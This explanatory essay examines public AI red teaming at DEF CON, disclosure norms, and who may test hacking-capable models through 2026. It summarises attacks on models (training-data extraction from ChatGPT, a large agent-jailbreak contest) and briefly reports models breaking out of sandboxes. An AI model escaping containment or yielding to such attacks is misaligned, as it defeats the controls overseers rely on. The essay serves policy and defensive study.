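McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could list permitted uses and treat everything else as off limits, instead of claiming that a model can do almost anything and adding exceptions after something goes wrong. This would make flaws easier to identify, but it would also let a developer avoid awkward reports by leaving a popular use off the list. Hackers therefore need some influence over what developers must put in a card, so Moss's other demand, that hackers help write the rules, matters more for AI than it did for voting machines.

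### Who is hurt by early publication

Cattell wants to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. But if Shostack is right that early publication often causes problems only for the organisation running the system, then delaying publication often protects little more than that organisation's reputation.

Shea-Blymyer's finding fits this description. Nobody could use OLMo's invented Nevada bill to attack another user. The risk was that someone would believe the answer, and early publication would have warned them. It might have embarrassed Ai2, but a delay would have left users less safe.

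Leaked training data is a different matter. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text it had learned from, which can include the personal details of people who have never used it. Publishing at once would have let anyone extract those details, so the researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days. OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after they published, and it also amended its terms of use to forbid the technique. The researchers therefore had good reason both to wait and to set a deadline.

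Shostack's doubt is therefore right for only some flaws, depending on whether a stranger could use the report to hurt someone. How a developer distributes its model also matters. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, whereas Cisco had to wait for customers to install its fix. But nobody can recall a model like OLMo from people who have downloaded it, so waiting may not help them.

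Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a fix will eventually arrive. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who said the comparison with cybersecurity "completely falls flat" because AI has no definitive patch. A developer may make a failure rarer without eliminating it, and someone then has to decide how rare it must be before it is published. McGregor and colleagues leave open the question of when to disclose.

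### Security theatre and other objections

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied six red-teaming exercises, including the first at DEF CON. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them much. Singh and colleagues, from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. The Alliance was a partner in the first Generative Red Team, so this criticism comes partly from insiders.

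Some critics say a hacker conference leaves out most of the people AI affects. McGregor and colleagues concede that their panel could handle the reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. Other critics say the volunteers lack expertise. The governance expert who rejected the patch comparison also complained to Singh and colleagues that testers were "literally people you pick off the street".

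Unrepresentative testers can still prove that a flaw exists, but they cannot show how often ordinary users will encounter it or that a model is safe for people unlike themselves. Amateurs also notice things that experts would not think to check. At the 2023 event, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got a general answer with no specifics. Few professional testers would have known enough about the town to judge that answer.

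Feffer and colleagues also object that the goals of red teaming are often vague. Volunteers with little time tend to go after the failures that are easiest to produce, and may never try the harder ones. The researchers suggest giving a large group of outsiders open-ended instructions, more resources and support from experts, a combination that none of their six cases had tried. The second Generative Red Team came fairly close to this, with two days of testing, few initial directions and specialists the panel could consult. It also judged success against the model card, a much clearer standard than the one used in 2023.

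Testers still concentrated on WildGuard, the easiest target, so the event revealed little about OLMo's other uses. In the organisers' defence, AI Village had said beforehand that the main aim was to teach people how professionals evaluate models. By that standard, the security engineer is a success. But only about one participant in ten earned a bounty, and nobody appears to have measured what the rest learned. Singh and colleagues also value public events mainly for education, but doubt that such events satisfy security professionals who want to discover new kinds of failure.

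A more serious problem is that developers have no duty to fix what testers find. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied uncovered harmful behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold its model. Follow-up was often so unclear that they warn red teaming could become "approval-stamping". A developer's former contract tester told Singh and colleagues that he never learned whether his findings had changed anything.

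Feffer and colleagues partly answer the criticism themselves. In every case they studied, red teaming seemed to reveal harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed, and a developer cannot fix a problem it does not know about. The second Generative Red Team also improved on the first by making the developer's representatives answer reports during the event. The representatives did change the model card, but a warning there helps only people who read it. Because Ai2 had volunteered, the event also does not show how a company would treat reports that threatened its sales.

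Lastly, critics say companies benefit from the publicity. Gillespie and colleagues' *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that developers present red teaming as proof that they are responsible, while the public knows very little about how they do it. A student who took part in 2023 told Singh and colleagues that such events make companies look good when "they're just harvesting data".

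Open records are the best defence against this. AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and answer from the second test, which would let outsiders check any flattering account of it. Companies' desire for good publicity can also benefit the public. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that companies invest heavily in testing before a launch because they fear embarrassing failures in the first week.

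But publishing the records does not give the public any more power over the product. Singh and colleagues object that companies invite people to test systems only after building them. Developers might answer that test results help shape the next version. Singh and colleagues accept that the results are useful for training, but consider supplying data a very narrow form of participation. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the hackers' reports, but Ai2 would decide how to use them.

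## Mid-2025 to 2026: who may test more capable AI

Anyone could already download OLMo when hackers tested it in 2024, so the test gave them no access they didn't already have. Since then, AI systems have become much better at breaking into software, and companies and the US government have restricted who can use some of the strongest ones. Moss has not addressed these restrictions in his reported remarks since mid-2025.

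Moss opened Black Hat on 6 August 2025 by asking who felt they really understood what was going on, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025). He answered "Nobody", explaining that too much was changing at once and that "we don't fully know what AI will disrupt yet".

He was more hopeful on the closing panel. IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* reports that Moss and Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google, agreed that AI would help defenders quickly shut down accounts and send malicious code for review. Adkins added that people would need a while to trust it. Seven months later, three prominent security specialists were more pessimistic, telling Otto (2026) in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.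 Both views could be right, since a company might get better at removing intruders while AI also gives them more ways in.

Moss defended his dealings with officials in an August 2025 interview with Recorded Future News, *Jeff Moss on DEF CON and its shadow power* (Temple-Raston and Powers, 2025), whose introduction mentions the government quietly recruiting at the conference. He said that without "a seat at the table", you may find that the decision goes against you. In *When counterculture and empire merge*, Poulson quotes this as a symptom of DEF CON's close ties to American military and intelligence agencies, which he thinks contradict its countercultural image. He also objects to its expansion into Bahrain and Singapore, which he calls authoritarian.

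DEF CON and HTX, a government agency that develops technology for Singapore's police and other public safety services, held the Singapore conference in April 2026 (Yap, 2026, *Inside DEF CON Singapore*). One contestant had doubted that a hacker conference should have a government co-organiser, but liked the atmosphere once there (uzyn, 2026, *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*).

Moss's remarks in Singapore are the closest he has recently come to a position on AI policy. HTX (2026) reported that he wanted more transparency, more accountability from big technology companies, closer cooperation between policymakers, researchers and the security community, and "outcome-based regulation", which normally means rules that set the result a company must achieve but not the method. The agency paraphrased these views, and the only passage it quoted directly, "All problems are global problems", is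 about international cooperation. Somebody has to check whether a company has achieved the required outcome, and independent hackers are an obvious choice, but HTX does not report Moss suggesting them for this role.

He also gave an interview to the broadcaster CNA, whose *‘Shadow AI’ emerging as major cybersecurity threat* reported his warning that companies and their employees could be exposing sensitive data by accident. "Shadow AI" usually means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. No remarks of his on testing AI have surfaced from DEF CON 34 that August. DEF CON's news page *Call for Hosts* (2026) explained the conference's theme, "Agency", as "self-determination in our use of tech". Restricted models are somewhat at odds with that theme, but the notice is unsigned and does not mention them.

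### The next Almanack

DEF CON Franklin released its Almanack on the 2025 conference in February 2026. Adam Shostack edited it again, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DEF CON 33 Hackers Almanack* (2026). The new verdict on AI red teaming is only slightly milder than the earlier "bullshit". Global standards for it "remain largely performative", according to the announcement from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

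Sven Cattell originally wanted developers to run disclosure programs based on better model cards. The new Almanack instead calls for standards bodies that are independent of governments and trusted around the world, because industry has not done the job itself. Such a body could decide what every model card must cover, so developers could no longer avoid reports by leaving out a popular use. Developers would still need a reason to comply, such as a law or customer demand.

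Bozdemir was more optimistic about the conference in *DEF CON 33*, reporting that speakers had moved on from defining AI red teaming to making it repeatable and tying it to real risks. She works for HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and sells AI testing, so she has a professional interest in the field maturing.

In a statement for the university's announcement, Moss said policymakers had been unable to keep up with what hackers found. He listed cryptography, privacy, disclosure, makers' liability and election security, but not AI. As with the previous Almanack, the criticism of red teaming cannot be assumed to be his.

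### AI that tests software

Much of the new Almanack's material on AI is about AI agents testing ordinary software, whereas the Generative Red Team had people test AI. In 2025 researchers showed such agents finding flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

DEF CON had already hosted the largest public trial of this idea. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams built systems that had to find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs so they could count what each system missed. At the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and fixed 15. Seven teams reached the 2025 final, where fixing a flaw earned more points than finding one, according to the security company Mondoo.

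DARPA (2025) gave the final results in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*:

| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws fixed | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta won, and Goldman (2025) reported on the ceremony.

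The two rounds used different flaws, and only the best teams reached the final, so the percentages overstate how much any single system improved. The 18 real flaws are better evidence that the systems would be useful outside a contest, although nobody knows how many others the systems missed.

An AI that tests software also has a much clearer target than a person who tests a chatbot. A program can automatically check whether a fix stops an attack and whether the software still works, while the judges of the 2023 chatbot test had no such check.

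AI soon began competing alongside human hackers. At DEF CON's 2025 capture-the-flag contest, in which teams score by breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs, the team Blue Water learned from a judge that its AI agent had already solved a challenge. DEF CON called this "an exciting novelty" and expected it to be normal by 2026. On a podcast from the security company Forcepoint, Jake Braun, co-founder of DEF CON Franklin, discussed AI systems that now place in the top 10% of such contests.

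### Why hacking skill complicates open access

A hacker who gets past the safeguards of an AI model that is good at hacking can use it to attack other people's systems, whereas breaking into a voting machine at DEF CON teaches a hacker only about that kind of machine. To measure how dangerous such a model is, testers may also need a version without safeguards, which is the version criminals would most want.

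The assistance matters most to people with little skill of their own. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, compared AI agents with humans on offensive operations and reached the conclusion in its title. A capable model helps expert criminals work faster, but it also enables novices, who are far more numerous, to carry out attacks they could not manage alone.

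The large crowd that is the main strength of public red teaming becomes a liability here. If, for illustration, each of 2,200 testers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing or leaking an unrestricted model, the chance that at least one will do so is 89%. That is also the chance that at least one will find a flaw that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding. With 20 vetted testers, the chance of misuse or a leak would be about 2%, even if vetting made no individual tester more trustworthy. The problem disappears if the public can already use the same model in the same form.

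Vetting also has drawbacks. It gives some hackers more access than others, whereas Moss had let anyone into the first DEF CON. At DEF CON Singapore, Anthropic's Claude refused to help uzyn with part of a hacking contest. He later learned that some contestants who worked in the security industry had access to an "unblocked" version. Anthropic had reason to trust professionals more than strangers, but amateurs had to use a weaker tool.

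The US government has restricted access more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *An open letter* on AI and cybersecurity, which appears to concern this order, complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Its signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI, but they wanted any rules to rely on scientific evaluations, be made democratically and enforced openly, and give companies time to fix problems.

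Restricting one company's models also does little if a comparable model is free to download. Geller (2026), in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer’s big cybersecurity conference*, reported that the main worries at Black Hat in August 2026 included open Chinese models, as well as models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. Testing a model that can escape its sandbox is risky even for the company that made it, and would be riskier in a conference hall full of laptops.

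### Who may test in late 2026

By December 2026 several groups could test advanced models, on very different terms:

| Tester | Access | Independence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Fullest, including unreleased models | None | Some, under state laws |
| Testers a company commissions | Whatever the company grants | Limited, because the company chooses them | Depends on their agreement |
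| Outside auditors | Still to be settled | Partial, because the company hires them | Unclear under the White House accord |
| US government | Up to 30 days before release, by agreement | Independent of the company, but subject to politics | None apparent |
| The public | Released models, and whatever a contest provides | Greatest | None, and a company's rules may restrict it |

Company staff know their models best and can test them earliest, but their employer profits from a release. State laws now require some openness from large developers. California already makes them publish safety frameworks for managing serious risks, and New York will from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These frameworks describe a company's plans, but outsiders still need evidence of how a particular model behaves.

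Companies also bring in outside testers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI commissions work from a network of researchers, choosing which of them to use, and that some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can offer rare expertise, but they cannot insist on testing something the company would rather leave untested.

Audits are about to become more common. Under a voluntary White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before those standards exist. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier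 AI* (2026). An auditor can demand records that a hacker would never see. But auditing a company's controls is different from attacking its model, so a company could pass an audit while its model still had flaws that nobody had looked for.

The government gets its early access through a framework that a June 2026 executive order describes as voluntary, though Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not explain how the framework worked. Moss could accept CISA rejecting his group's advice because the agency gave its reasons. Hackers cannot judge the government's AI tests that way while the framework remains secret.

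The public has the least access and the most freedom to choose what to look for. Bounties and contests can still be very large. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran an online contest, with support from Britain's AI Security Institute, in which anyone could try to make AI agents break their rules. Agents can take actions, such as sending messages or using other software, so their failures can do more damage than a bad answer. Zou, Lin and colleagues reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. That was more than 20 times the number of successes that judges accepted at the first Generative Red Team.

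About one attempt in 30 succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Zou and colleagues also found that larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so developers could not expect the problem to fade as their models improved.

The contest is good evidence that volunteers can still find failures in advanced systems. Prizes have also grown. Learn Prompting's *What to Expect at Your First AI Red-Teaming Event* (2024) announced a public contest with $500,000 in prizes, more than 60 times what hackers earned at the second Generative Red Team. But volunteers can attack only the systems that a contest's organisers offer them, so they cannot choose to examine a model that a company keeps for its own use.

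### Safe harbour and flaw reports

Outsiders who test a released model without an invitation risk having the developer close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They wrote that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers, but that AI safety researchers did not yet have the same protection.

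Longpre and a larger group of co-authors made a fuller proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted researchers to follow agreed rules while testing and to report AI flaws on a standard form that would help developers reproduce and rank them. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer safe harbour to researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

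The shared system is what conventional disclosure most clearly lacks. The router flaw Michael Lynn exposed concerned one manufacturer, but some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. A researcher who privately reports such a jailbreak to only one company leaves the others exposed. Sharing the report widely would warn them but also make a leak more likely.

In its summary of a paper on AI flaw disclosure, HackerOne stressed that outsiders often find problems that people close to a system miss, and that unclear legal protection still deters these outsiders. In January 2026 the company launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). When an organisation adopts it, researchers know in advance what that organisation permits. But adoption is voluntary, and one company's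 promise does not bind other companies or prosecutors.

Safe harbour does not guarantee researchers a right to publish. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's disclosure policy asks them to do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and limits what they may reveal about it. Without an end date, such limits would let the company control what the public learns.

Safe harbour also does not give anyone access to unreleased models or models reserved for approved customers. It protects people who test what they can already use, so Longpre and colleagues' proposal would help most with testing the products that ordinary people use.

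Researchers still lack settled legal protection in the United States. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, is campaigning for better treatment of AI red teaming and conventional security research. In late 2026 the council urged the government's new AI task force to protect people who test systems in good faith. In 2005 Moss asked American courts and lawmakers to settle a similar question about reverse engineering.
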